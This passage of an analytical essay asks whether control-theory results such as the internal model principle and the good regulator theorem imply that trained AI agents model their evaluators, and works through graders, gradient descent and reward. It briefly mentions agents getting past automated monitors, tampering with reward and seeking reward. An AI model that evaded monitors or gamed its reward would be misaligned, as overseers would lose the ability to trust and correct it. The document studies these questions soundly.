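The missed change breaks the grader's rule, and the correspondence fails for both agents that rely on a routine. The alternator stays out of step and gets every later day wrong. The corrector repeats its full check on Thursday, when the grader is strict again, and is back in step after one bad day. It recovers because of how it responds to the error, but that response is not part of the model, since G describes only what the agent does while it is making no errors.

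If the grader had kept to its rule, the correspondence would have held for all three agents. The alternator fails the stability condition because it never recovers from a bad state, but the proof needs only that settled states lead to settled states. The reader qualifies because error feedback, as Wonham defines it, concerns what follows from the agent's state, not what causes it. As long as the grader alternates reliably, a full check today means a quick check tomorrow, even though the notice determines both and the reader can't continue without it.

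### Noise, and an assumption that is hard to motivate

If the grader randomly fails to change its standard on 5% of days, the corrector is right on 95% of days, and no agent that must choose before learning the day's standard can do better. The alternator is right only about half the time in the long run.

But the theorem no longer applies to the corrector, because it keeps leaving the good states. Counting all four joint states as good would allow for occasional bad days, but error feedback would then fail, because the corrector's present state would no longer determine its next one. After a full check, it does a quick check if the day went well and another full check if the day went badly.

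Baltieri and colleagues make this objection about control in general. They note that many strategies violate the assumption that the regulator runs on its own while the system is at the target. For example, a regulator that uses error feedback to keep a noisy system within some margin of a reference value has to react to the noise while the system is still inside the margin. An agent that tries to keep a noisy score above some threshold is in the same position.

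They have more trouble with the assumption that each exosystem state has only one settled joint state, which they call "hard to motivate in practice". The assumption fits evaluators poorly because many different programs can pass the same test suite, so the state of the test suite doesn't determine the state of the agent or its program.

Without this assumption, Baltieri and colleagues can still prove that the regulator models the whole settled system, which includes the plant and the regulator itself as well as the exosystem. Their definition also lets the mapping merge states, so the model can be very coarse. The mapping they use is c, the function that reads off the regulator's part. An agent that counts the days of the week, and whose work passes whatever it does, would model the system that contains it, but only because it is part of that system. Baltieri and colleagues call a model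 trivial when the modelling part and the rest evolve independently, since knowledge of one then gives no knowledge of the other.

### Beliefs that ignore the evidence

Bayesian filtering is a standard method for tracking a hidden state that changes. It starts with a probability distribution over possible states, predicts how the state may have changed, and updates the distribution after each observation. Cognitive scientists who say that the brain has an internal model often mean something like this.

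Baltieri and colleagues show that any regulator with a model in the theorem's sense can be interpreted as a filter of this kind. Its beliefs are sets of possibilities, without probabilities. When the regulator is in state C, its belief is the set of outside states that correspond to C. In the grader example, the full-check state amounts to the belief that the standard is strict, and the quick-check state, which the agent is in the next day, amounts to the belief that it is lenient.

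It is a very limited kind of filtering, because observations never change the beliefs. The regulator takes no input while regulation is perfect, so its beliefs change only by the rule G. For example, the alternator goes on "believing" in the usual schedule for days after the grader has departed from it.

The beliefs that belong to different regulator states also never overlap. A person can be certain that the standard is strict, or unsure whether it is strict or lenient, but a regulator of this kind can't have a separate state for each of these beliefs, because both include "strict" as a possibility.

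### Springs, rocks and clocks

The reader met the theorem's conditions although nothing inside it could anticipate the grader. Thobani's main objection to the theorem uses a similar system, a bicycle with a suspension spring on bumpy ground. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, which Thobani describes by its height and by how much the height is about to change. The plant is the frame, the regulator is the spring, and the state is good when the bike is level. The change in height halves at each step until it is small enough to count as zero. The height of the ground determines the force on the spring, which determines the spring's length. Each state of the ground therefore has its own state of the spring, and all the theorem's conditions hold.

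Yet nobody could use the spring to predict what the ground will do next, because all the spring's information comes from the ground at that moment. If the spring were in a workshop, it would not reproduce the ground's behavior at all.

One could repair the theorem by requiring that the exosystem have no causal influence on the regulator while regulation is perfect. This would exclude both the spring and the reader. Thobani replies that people who cite the theorem rarely check for any such condition. For example, the psychologist Martin Seligman and his co-authors cite Conant and Ashby's theorem to argue that the brain builds and uses a model of its environment, meaning something that can simulate possible futures.

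Thobani also argues that the repair is not enough. The counterexample is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock far up the beach, a low one drags it down to the seabed, and no later wave moves it. The steady radioactive decay of the rock's atoms serves as a clock. The rock's position depends on whether the first wave was high or low, and the clock gives the time, so together they determine the height of the current wave. If we group the rock's states by the wave that occurs with them, the groups match the waves one to one, even though no wave since the first has influenced the rock.

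Thobani adds that a person could use the rock to predict waves only if they could identify these groups without looking at the waves. This objection is weak when the waves simply alternate, because the groups then correspond to odd and even hours, which a person can identify without looking at the waves. The better objection is that the rock itself does not use the correspondence.

Two accurate clocks in different towns raise the same problem without any grouping of states. Their hands always correspond exactly, but stopping one clock has no effect on the other. The correspondence is also symmetric, so by this standard each clock models the other. The alternator and its grader are like these clocks, so the theorem gives as much reason to say that the grader models the agent as that the agent models the grader.

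The general theorem isn't evidence of a model, because the reader regulates and meets the theorem's conditions without containing a signal copy. A defender can object that the rock doesn't regulate anything, and that the spring hardly does, since the bike in Thobani's example becomes level only when the ground does. This is a good defence of the linear theorem, which describes useful regulators such as the integrator that keeps the room at its target, but it doesn't apply to the reader.

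### A theorem or a definition?

The general version also has a problem that doesn't depend on odd examples, which is that its assumptions are equivalent to its conclusion. Its proof shows that error feedback and detectability make the correspondence one to one. The reverse also holds, as *Distilling the internal model principle* notes for a simplified version in which every state is a good one. Suppose the regulator's states already match the settled states one to one. Then two settled states with the same regulator state are the same state, so they have the same future, which is error feedback. Two different settled states have different regulator states, so they differ at the first observation, which is detectability.

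For a system that has settled, the assumptions and the conclusion are equivalent. The result then shows only that if every state of a system gets its own label, the labels follow a rule that mirrors the system's rule, which is true of any system. On this view, the result is closer to a definition of "internal model" than to a discovery about regulators.

The theorem is still useful when there are independent reasons to expect its conditions to hold, as there often are in engineering. A designer who builds a regulator that responds only to errors knows that it will run on its own once the errors are gone, and engineers can test for detectability, a standard property. Nobody builds error feedback into a trained agent in this way, so anyone applying the theorem to one has to show that, while its scores are good, its next internal state depends only on its current one. This would be hard to show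 for a language model, because its internal state depends heavily on whatever text arrives next.

### Every good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different theorem that avoids these conditions in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They consider an agent that takes actions and receives sensor readings, which may reveal only part of its environment. An observer decides which joint states of agent and environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of good joint states that the system never leaves once it is inside.

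Write X for the agent's state and Y for the environment's. The observer can then attribute a belief to each agent state:

belief(X) = all the states Y for which (X, Y) is in R.

A reasoner who holds this belief, takes an action and gets a reading can work out which environment states are now possible. The beliefs update consistently if the agent's next belief includes all of these states. It may include others too, because the definition lets the agent forget.

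Virgo and colleagues prove that the beliefs update consistently exactly when the system can't leave R. This is because, if the next joint state is still in R, the environment's next state is by definition among those that the agent's next state allows. Every state in R is good, so the agent always "believes" that its goal is met. An observer can therefore interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment that respond to what it senses.

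The result does not require autonomy at the target or assume that each environment state corresponds to only one joint state. It covers the reader as well as the corrector. It does not cover environments that involve chance, and Virgo and colleagues say the extension to them is not obvious.

However, the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop does its job by being there. It has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one, unchanging belief to it. The theorem applies to the doorstop as well as to a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue until one suspect remains. A program that always passes an unchanging test by printing one fixed answer has the same kind of model as the doorstop.

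The beliefs also depend on the observer, who chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and how it is supposed to pursue that goal. If an observer of the grader example counts only error-free days as good, the full-check state means "the standard is strict". Another observer might count every day as good, perhaps because the grader's verdict has no consequences, and take all four joint states as R. The same state then means only "the standard is strict or lenient".

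Virgo and colleagues insist that the choice is not arbitrary, since the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system. Even so, the theorem is of little use to a developer. One can interpret any agent that keeps its evaluator satisfied as having a model of the evaluator, but the theorem doesn't show whether that model is more like the detective's or the doorstop's, or what to look for inside the network.

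### Three meanings of "model"

*Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the principle as a template for many possible theorems. The meaning of "model" varies with the theorem, and it is important to distinguish three meanings when applying the principle to evaluators.

The linear theorem and Sontag's version both require a *signal copy*. For nonlinear systems, Bin and colleagues describe the internal model as a model of the input that holds the error at zero, and this input may differ greatly from the source. Suppose a disturbance oscillates as sin(2t), but the plant responds to its square. Since sin²(2t) = ½ − ½cos(4t), the regulator needs an integrator for the constant and an oscillator of frequency 4. It contains no oscillator at the source's frequency of 2.

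The general theorem establishes a *structural correspondence*, but only for settled states. The reader has a structural correspondence but no signal copy, because it generates nothing when left alone. The regulator that handles the squared signal has a signal copy, but its states don't match the source's one to one. Opposite points in the source's cycle have the same square, so they leave the regulator in the same state.

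An *evaluator representation* is an internal state that predicts what the evaluator will approve and on which the agent's behaviour depends. It is the closest of the three to Craik's working model and the river in the pilot's head. It also fits Thobani's account of what the theorem leaves out. For Thobani, a real model makes predictions about its target, and the agent can use them to succeed at a task. Thobani suggests that a real model may also need some ability to run without outside input, but doubts that it must be fully independent.

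The difference shows when the agent faces a new choice. Suppose it has written a weak report on a strict day and learns that it may hold the report back. An agent that represents the grader could predict that the report will fail today and pass tomorrow, so it could wait. The alternator can't do this because its two states set how much checking it does, and nothing in it connects those states to whether a particular report will pass.

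The argument about evaluators needs a model in this last sense, and neither the linear theorem nor the general one establishes one. An agent may still represent its evaluator. For example, a language model can read a grader's written criteria, predict what the grader will approve, and write accordingly. It fails the conditions of both theorems because it is not running on its own, may never meet the same grader twice, and will sometimes be wrong.

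## Which part of a training setup plays the regulator?

A regulator needs an error signal, a target and enough time to correct its mistakes. At least three parts of a training setup might qualify: the *training loop*, which adjusts the policy's weights over a training run; the policy within an *episode*, which is one attempt at a task or one conversation; and the deployed policy, whose weights are frozen. The argument that an agent must model its evaluator treats the agent as the regulator, so its conclusion applies to the agent only if the policy itself qualifies.

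| Candidate | Error signal from the evaluator | Target | Time available for correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loop | Yes, computed from the scores | A gradient of zero | The whole training run |
| Policy within an episode | Usually none, but sometimes test results or scores | Only if the task sets one | One episode |
| Deployed policy | Usually none | None from the evaluator | Weights no longer change |

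### Where the reward goes

In ordinary training, the reward is an input to the update formula, not to the policy. Suppose a language model finishes answering a question and a reward model then gives the answer a score of 0.7. The training program uses the score to change the language model's weights and starts another episode with an empty context. A score of 0.2 would have led to different weights, but the policy's computation while producing that answer would have been the same.

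An optimal policy may not need memory. Belomestny and colleagues cite a theorem that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, provided that the agent can observe the full state and the rules of the environment and the reward stay fixed. Such a policy keeps no running total or record of earlier rewards. It has no part that could generate a signal without input, so an agent can perform optimally by its evaluator's standard without containing a signal copy.

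The theorem doesn't cover agents that see only part of the state. If a grader's current standard is hidden, for example, the agent may have to infer it from earlier events, which requires memory.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner (2022) uses the same facts about where the reward goes to draw a conclusion about goals. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that this does not by itself make the agent pursue reward. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" because "reward" suggests something pleasant that an agent would naturally want.

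In his main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations active in the robot's network at that moment, which are mostly about trash and bins. Later the robot works out what the button does and could press it itself, but training has never strengthened any computation about doing so. Pressing it would also change the robot's future behaviour, perhaps so that it put less trash in the bin.

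Turner argues that training need not produce agents that seek reward, because selecting for high reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without making fitness their aim. The same argument counts against inferring from a high score that an agent models its evaluator, because an agent that represents only red objects would score just as well.

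Another objection is that certain learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner answers that the conditions for these proofs don't hold for agents in the real world. An agent that had to try every action would soon destroy itself, so real agents leave many possibilities untried, including most ways of tampering with their reward.

The strongest replies concern the argument's scope. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of algorithms. Gwern's reason is that an agent that predicts reward and plans for it will outperform one that only repeats what worked before. AlphaZero, which plays board games, searches through possible continuations and rates the final positions as wins or losses. Its designers wrote the rules for winning into the search,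 so it certainly contains its evaluator. Turner has since added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include the update formula given earlier.

Language models raise a different difficulty because they have read about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before they receive any reward. They may therefore already think about scoring while they work, and an update can strengthen those thoughts like any others. The 2022 essay did not analyse this case. Turner has since accepted the point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then.

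These replies give reasons why a policy might come to represent its evaluator, but none of them makes the reward an input to the policy or relies on control theory.

### Gradient descent is an integrator

The training loop is a much better candidate, because it does receive the scores and responds to them. Take a policy with a single weight θ and an evaluator that likes one value of it best. Call that value r, which here means the target and not the reward. Let the loss, the amount by which the policy falls short, be (θ − r)²/2. Its gradient is θ − r, which is exactly the error. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1,

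θ_next = θ − 0.1(θ − r).

If the weight starts at 0 and the target is 1, the weight goes to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and gradually approaches 1. The weight is always the sum of the corrections so far, which is the running total of the error multiplied by −0.1. When the error is zero, the weight stays where it is. *Control Interpretations for First-Order Optimization Methods* (2017) therefore classes plain gradient descent as pure integral control, the method that held the room at its target temperature.

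For a fixed evaluator, the signal copy that the linear theorem requires is therefore just the ability to hold a constant, which an integrator provides. Any training procedure that saves its weights between updates has this ability, so a network that learns to predict rainfall has the same integrator as one that learns to score well with a grader.

Now let the target move by 0.01 at every step, as it might if a grader slowly came to prefer longer answers. To keep up, the weight must also move by 0.01 per step. Each correction is a tenth of the error, so plain descent keeps following the target with an error of 0.1 and never closes the gap.

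Most training programs add *momentum*, which carries part of each step over into the next:

- v_next = 0.9v − 0.1(θ − r)
- θ_next = θ + v_next

Here v is the weight's velocity. Momentum cuts the lag to 0.01 but doesn't remove it, because the velocity is a leaky integrator. The velocity has to stay at 0.01 to keep pace with the target, but it loses a tenth of its value at every step, and only an error can replace what it loses.

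A second integrator that doesn't leak removes the lag:

- θ_next = θ + v − 0.1(θ − r)
- v_next = v − 0.01(θ − r)

The velocity settles at exactly 0.01, a copy of the target's drift, and keeps moving the weight when the error is zero. The term −0.1(θ − r), a correction proportional to the error, keeps the loop stable. Without it, the weight would swing around the target more and more widely.

The table gives the final error for each rule, or the amplitude of the error if it keeps oscillating. In the last column, the target oscillates by 1 above and below its average, with a period of 20 steps. The frozen weight starts at the right value, or at the target's average if the target oscillates.

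| Rule | Fixed target | Target drifts by 0.01 per step | Target swings by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weight | 0 | grows without limit | 1.0 |
| Plain descent | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Momentum of 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 3.1 |
| Second integrator | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

None of these rules tracks the swinging target well. Plain descent does no better than a frozen weight, and momentum's error is three times as large, because its natural frequency is close to the target's. Removing this error would require an oscillator with a period of 20 steps.

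The second integrator is also robust. If the evaluator doubles the penalty for every error, the lag under plain descent falls to 0.05, while the lag with the second integrator stays at zero.

The copy of the drift is in v, which belongs to the updating procedure, and the developers release only θ. So even a training loop that needs a model of how its evaluator changes can produce a policy that doesn't contain one.

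Ordinary training differs from this example in ways that keep the final error from being exactly zero. Reinforcement learning estimates its gradients from samples. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, plain descent leaves the weight fluctuating around a fixed target with a standard deviation of 0.23. Cutting the step size to 0.01 reduces this to 0.07 but increases the lag behind the drifting target from 0.1 to 1. Developers also often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, making the weight itself a leaky integrator. If the decay removes a thousandth of the weight per step, plain descent with a fixed target of 1 settles at 0.99.

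### Theorems about moving targets

Control theorists have proved general versions of this example. Bianchin and Van Scoy (2024), in *The Internal Model Principle of Time-Varying Optimization*, study algorithms that look for the lowest point of a loss while the loss changes. Let p be the outside state that makes the loss change, z the algorithm's internal state and x the point that the algorithm currently proposes. Then:

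- Exosystem: p′ = s(p)
- Gradient: y = ∇f(x, p)
- Algorithm: z′ = F(z, y), and x = G(z)

The mark ′ again means a rate of change. The algorithm can't measure p and receives only the gradient y, which it must bring to zero. By the theorem, it succeeds if and only if there is a smooth mapping σ from outside states to algorithm states that meets two conditions. Once the outside source has settled into its long-run pattern, an algorithm in state σ(p) that receives a zero gradient must move exactly as σ(p) moves when p follows its own rule. The point it proposes, G(σ(p)), must also make the gradient zero.

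Bianchin and Van Scoy also prove that different outside states correspond to different algorithm states, at least near the resting point. An algorithm that tracks exactly therefore has a structural correspondence with the outside source. It also has a signal copy, because it can keep moving correctly while its input is zero. Plain gradient descent meets the conditions only for constants, so it lags behind any signal that changes.

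The theorem's assumptions are strong. The loss must be convex (bowl-shaped), so that any point with zero gradient is a lowest point. The outside state must follow a fixed, smooth rule with no randomness and stay within bounds. The algorithm must be stable while the outside state is at rest, and it must start close enough to the right state. The theorem doesn't cover the earlier example, because a target that drifts forever doesn't stay within bounds. Bianchin and Van Scoy consider this kind of drift separately and find that a small leak in the algorithm's model can make the error grow without limit. Weight decay has this effect when the target keeps drifting.

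Neural network losses are not convex, and the paper gives an example of what can go wrong without convexity. One of its loss curves has a flat spot that disappears with the slightest increase in p. An algorithm that had settled there would then have no nearby point of zero gradient to follow.

The theorem also depends on the algorithm being unable to measure p. If it can measure p, a fixed formula x = H(p) is enough when a suitable one exists, and the algorithm needs no model of how p changes. The agent that read the grader's notice every morning is in this position. Bianchin and Van Scoy say that an algorithm that can't measure the outside state needs to know the rule the state follows.

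*Convex Synthesis of First-Order Methods for Time-Varying Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (Van Scoy and Bianchin, 2026) proves a stricter result for algorithms that work in separate steps, as training programs do. The result covers linear algorithms that must track the lowest point of every loss in a broad class of bowl-shaped losses. For a fixed loss, such an algorithm needs an integrator. For a changing one, it must be able to generate every frequency in the outside source and every frequency that combinations of these can produce, since a curved gradient can turn one frequency into several. If the source repeats every six steps, the algorithm must be able to generate cycles of six, three and two steps as well as a constant, so the necessary model can be larger than the source. Van Scoy and Bianchin also find that an accelerated method performs worse relative to plain gradient descent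 as the variation becomes more complex, much as momentum did with the swinging target.

Adding a model can greatly reduce error in practice. Bastianello, Carli and Zampieri (2022), in *Internal Model-Based Online Optimization*, tested one on a bowl-shaped loss with 500 variables. When the loss drifted steadily, plain gradient descent ended with an error of 7.61, a method that extrapolated from the last two gradients reached 5.81, and an algorithm with the right internal model reached about 5 × 10⁻¹². When the loss oscillated, the errors were 2.44, 1.87 and practically zero.

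The designers of such an algorithm need to know the kind of motion, such as its frequency, but not its size or timing. The algorithm beat plain gradient descent even with the frequency wrong by half. On other problems in the paper, it took longer to settle than the simpler methods did. The algorithm also has to settle again each time a steady drift changes speed. Bastianello and colleagues prove that a model is enough to track such losses exactly, but not that it is necessary.

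The designer need not supply the model. *Self-Identifying Internal Model-Based Online Optimization* (van Weerelt, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a routine that learns the pattern of change while the algorithm runs. A training program built this way would learn a model of how its evaluator drifts, but that model would again be part of the updating procedure.

Ordinary training has an integrator and often momentum, so at best it can exactly track only a fixed evaluator. If a company revises its grading criteria every month, the training loop lags behind the revisions. The theorems apply only to loops whose error goes to zero, so they don't imply that this loop contains a model of the revisions.

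### Maximising a score and removing an error

These theorems treat optimisation as regulation by taking the gradient as the error. The gradient is zero at the peak of a smooth score function, so an algorithm that brings the gradient to zero may have found the highest score, but a zero gradient does not guarantee a high score.

Suppose a model attempts a hard programming task eight times and every attempt scores 0. The average score b is also 0, so the error signal R − b is zero for each attempt, even though the scores are as low as they can be, and the update formula leaves the weights unchanged.

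Some scores have no maximum. If the score is the weight θ itself, the gradient is always 1, and a step size of 0.1 raises θ by 0.1 at every step. The policy keeps improving, but the error never shrinks, so nothing in the loop counts as successful regulation.

The level of the score can also change without affecting the gradient. If a grader raises every score by one more point each day, the average rises by the same amount and R − b stays the same. Bianchin and Van Scoy leave changes like this out of the exosystem because they don't affect which point is best. A training loop could therefore satisfy the theorem and contain no trace of the rise in scores.

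A pass-or-fail standard is closer to regulation. Once a program passes every test, the number of failures is zero and can't fall further. This gives the agent a real set point, but whether it can act as a regulator depends on whether it sees the test results.

### When feedback reaches the policy

Coding agents often do see the error signal. Suppose an agent runs ten tests and four fail. It edits the program, reruns the tests and finds one failure, then edits again and finds none. The policy's weights don't change during this, but the test results enter its context as text. The agent has an error signal, a target of zero failures and enough time to reach it.

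Here the policy does the regulating, but this requires very little inside it. The saved program holds all the earlier corrections, so an agent with no memory between edits could still finish the job from the latest list of failures. The file is the integrator, just as the water tank was an integrator for its own level. The tank's regulator still needed its own integrator because the tank might leak, but a saved file rarely loses its contents, so the agent doesn't need to contain a copy of the tests' requirements.

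The tests the agent can run may also differ from those that determine its reward. If developers score the program with a hidden test suite, the agent brings failures on the visible tests to zero, and any internal model it needed to do this would be a model of the visible tests.

A numerical score gives less guidance than a list of failures. Suppose a grader starts at 100 and deducts one point for every word an answer is over or under 200. An answer that scores 70 could have 170 words or 230, so the score, unlike an ordinary error signal, doesn't show whether to add or cut. An agent that doesn't know the maximum score also can't tell how large the mistake is. It has to find the right direction by experiment. After scoring 70 with 170 words, it can try 180, see the score rise to 80 and keep adding words, but to do this it has to remember its last attempt and how that attempt scored.

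Developers can also use *meta-reinforcement learning* to train a policy to learn from reward during an episode. The network has a memory and receives its previous action and reward as inputs. Training covers many tasks with different reward rules, so a policy does well only if it infers which rule applies. After training, the weights can stay frozen while the network continues to learn by updating its memory.

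A small example shows what control theory requires of such a network. A machine has two levers, and on each turn exactly one of them pays. In some episodes the same lever always pays. The policy can then repeat its last choice if it paid and switch if it didn't, which requires remembering only one lever. In other episodes the paying lever alternates, and this rule fails on every turn after its first mistake because it switches each time the machine does. Switching after a success and repeating after a failure works instead.

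If training mixes the two kinds of episode, the machine can be in four states, since it may be fixed or alternating and either lever may pay next. A policy can tell these apart in two turns. For example, if it pulls the left lever twice and only the first pull pays, the machine is alternating. From then on, a good policy never makes a mistake. Every reward is the same, so the policy can no longer use the rewards to work out which lever to pull and has to produce the sequence from memory.

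The general theorem's conditions hold here, and the policy must have at least four memory states that change as the machine's states do. Unlike the agent that read a notice, this policy has to generate the sequence itself, so it also contains a signal copy. In this case, good regulation does imply that the policy itself contains a model of the evaluator's pattern, where the evaluator is the reward rule.

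The theorem applies to the lever machine because the policy receives the reward as input, the rule varies between episodes, the policy can't observe the rule directly, and its errors eventually stop. If the right lever paid only 80% of the time, failures would continue indefinitely and the theorem would no longer apply. If the machine always worked the same way and started in the same state, training could build the right sequence of actions into the policy, which could then work without using the rewards as input.

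A language model can be in a similar position if its context contains earlier answers and their scores. It may infer what the grader rewards, but the scores in a conversation rarely follow a fixed rule that the model could go on to match without error.

A policy that never sees its reward might still be able to regulate it through other observations. Bianchin and Van Scoy (2025), in *Feedback Optimization of Dynamical Systems in Time-Varying Environments*, prove that their earlier result also holds for a controller that can't measure the gradient it has to bring to zero. They illustrate the problem with a two-wheeled balancing robot whose only sensor measures how fast it is tilting. A standard regulator can bring that speed to zero but leave the robot leaning. Their controller estimates the tilt from the sensor readings and a model of the robot, and brings the robot upright. So the principle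 could still apply to a policy that doesn't see its reward. But the result assumes a convex loss, a disturbance that follows a fixed rule, and a plant with a single resting state for each combination of control and disturbance. None of these assumptions holds for a conversation or a programming task.

### After deployment

Freezing the weights ends the corrections from training. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the target states an agent pursues from the success metrics that judge it. It notes that after deployment, an agent with a training cut-off still chooses actions but no longer learns new targets from feedback. People act and learn new targets at the same time. A deployed policy may still hold a target within an episode, as the coding agent does, but it usually gets no error signal from the evaluator that trained it.

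The deployed policy resembles a feedforward controller for the room, with constants that its designer fixed in advance. Training likewise fixes weights that gave good results with a particular evaluator. If that evaluator favoured answers of 200 words, the policy may keep writing about 200 words, which it can do without representing the evaluator. If the preferred length then rises by one word a day, the policy will be 100 words short after 100 days, and nothing inside it will detect the shortfall.

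Some systems keep receiving feedback after deployment. An agent may save notes on which of its answers users rejected and read them at the start of later conversations, and the notes can then act as its integrator. Developers may also collect users' ratings and train a new version of the policy every few months. The regulator is then the whole cycle of release, rating and retraining. Suppose users' tastes drift steadily and the developers keep up by forecasting the drift and adjusting their reward model in advance. The copy of the drift is then in the developers' forecast, and each policy they release can still be fixed.

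## What changes when the evaluator responds to the agent?

The internal model principle assumes that the exosystem takes no input from the regulator or the plant. Few evaluators meet this assumption, because their actions usually depend on what the agent has done.

A fixed test suite comes closest to meeting the assumption, because its requirements never change, although its results depend on the program the agent submits. A reward model is further from meeting it, because developers fit the model to people's judgements of particular answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard practice is to take those answers from a mixture of existing policies, according to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026). As training changes the policy, its answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from. According to *Off-Policy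 Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward model then stops being the best available approximation of people's judgements, and training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. If developers collect judgements of the new answers and refit the reward model, the agent's behaviour helps determine how its next evaluator will score it.

Human overseers learn too. A reviewer who notices that an agent pads its reports may start deducting points for length. Developers also update automated monitors after an agent gets past them.

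### A reactive evaluator is part of the plant

The plant, unlike the exosystem, changes in response to the regulator, so an evaluator that reacts to the agent belongs to the plant. The linear theorem requires a copy of the exosystem's signals but not of the plant, so the agent has to copy less of an evaluator's behaviour when more of that behaviour is a reaction to the agent.

An analyst can also divide one evaluator between the exosystem and the plant, because Wonham's exosystem only represents disturbances and need not be a separate object. For example, a grader's moods belong in the exosystem if the agent doesn't affect them, while the grader's reactions to the agent belong in the plant.

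The version of the general theorem that Baltieri and colleagues consider stronger does cover evaluators that respond to the agent. In that version, the regulator models the whole settled system, including the plant. But the model can be so coarse that the regulator is in the same state whatever the evaluator is doing.

### A grader with an unknown reaction

Suppose a grader scores reports partly on how detailed they are. Let a be the amount of detail, c the number of points the grader gives for each unit of it, and w the points it gives for reasons the agent can't affect:

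score = c·a + w

After each report, the agent compares the score with a target and changes the amount of detail by half the difference:

a_new = a − 0.5(score − target)

The same rule could describe a training loop that adjusts the policy between reports. If w is constant, putting the new value of a into the first equation gives

new error = (1 − 0.5c) × old error.

The error shrinks to zero if 1 − 0.5c is between −1 and 1, so c must be between 0 and 4. The table shows the scores of five successive reports when the target is 100, w is 20 and the first report has no detail.

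| Points per unit of detail (c) | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 | Report 5 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 20 | 140 | 80 | 110 | 95 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 220 | −80 | 370 | −305 | none |
| −1 | 20 | −20 | −80 | −170 | −305 | none |

The rule doesn't contain c, yet it works for graders with very different reactions. The final amount of detail doesn't determine c either, because it is 80 units both when c is 1 and w is 20 and when c is 0.5 and w is 60.

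When c is negative, the grader gives lower scores for more detail. The agent responds to a low score by adding detail, which lowers the score further. So whoever chose the rule had to know the sign of c and roughly how large it could be. That is very little knowledge about the evaluator, and its only trace in the agent is the number −0.5.

The grader can also have a memory. Suppose the score is a − 0.5h + w, where h is the grader's expected level of detail and moves a tenth of the way towards a after every report. The agent's rule still brings the score to 100, with 160 units of detail, even though the agent contains no copy of h.

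If the grader gets completely used to detail, the score is a − h + w, and no constant amount of detail can keep the score above 20. Under the same rule, the agent ends up making each report 6.7 units more detailed than the last and still scores only 87. No linear regulator can reach the target while keeping the loop stable, because the plant cancels constant inputs.

The agent now has to copy only the independent motion of w. While w is constant, one integrator is enough, and the agent already has one because it carries the amount of detail over from one report to the next. If w falls by one point per report and c is 1, the score ends up two points below the target. A second integrator, like the one that let a training loop follow a drifting target, removes this error. Its value settles at 1/c units, the extra detail each report needs. That value depends on the grader's reaction, but the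 agent needs the second integrator only because w drifts.

### How the evaluator can come back

A defender of the argument about evaluators has a good reply from nonlinear control. In a linear system, the output that the regulator needs to hold the error at zero has the same frequencies as the exosystem. In a nonlinear system, it also depends on the plant. Byrnes and Isidori, in *Nonlinear Internal Models for Output Regulation*, consider plants of the form

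- z′ = f₀(z, w) + f₁(z, e, w)e
- e′ = q(z, e, w) + u

Here ′ means a rate of change, w is the state of the exosystem, z is the rest of the plant's state, e is the error and u is the regulator's output. If the error stays at zero, so does its rate of change, and the second equation gives

u = −q(z, 0, w).

This is the steady-state condition. The regulator receives only the error, so it has to generate this output internally. If the plant includes a reactive evaluator, z includes the evaluator's internal state, and the output the regulator must generate depends on that state.

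Earlier theory assumed that z would settle to an equilibrium if nothing disturbed it, but Byrnes and Isidori allow it to keep moving. For example, an overseer might cycle regularly between strictness and leniency even while the agent's score stays on target. The agent would then have to generate the effect of that cycle, even if nothing outside the overseer ever changed.

Their regulator requires the required output and its first few derivatives to determine the next derivative. A mapping then takes each joint state of plant and exosystem to a state of the internal model and preserves how the states change over time. This structural correspondence includes the evaluator. In their 2022 review, Bin and colleagues work in the other direction, showing that a controller that receives only the error must incorporate a model of the required output.

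A grader with diminishing returns shows how much this adds. Suppose reports arrive in a continuous stream and the score is 10√a + w, with w = 20 + 10 sin(t). Keeping the score at 100 requires √a = 8 − sin(t), and so

a = 64.5 − 16 sin(t) − 0.5 cos(2t).

The grader's independent motion consists only of a constant and an oscillation of frequency 1. The agent needs an integrator and oscillators of frequencies 1 and 2. It needs the frequency-2 oscillator because of how the grader reacts to detail. If the grader used a cube root, the agent would also need an oscillator of frequency 3.

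The reply therefore partly succeeds, because a reactive evaluator can affect what the agent must contain. But the agent models the output it has to produce, not the evaluator that requires it. The integrator and two oscillators don't contain the square root, and they would work equally well for any other grader that required exactly the same changes.

### Approximate and adaptive regulators

The reply also depends on exact, robust regulation. In their paper on robustness, Bin and colleagues prove that this is impossible for some nonlinear problems. In their simple example, the error changes at the rate w₁ + u, where w₁ is a sine wave of known frequency. One oscillator is enough if the plant stays linear, but exact, robust regulation becomes impossible if the way the disturbance enters the plant can be distorted in any small, continuous way.

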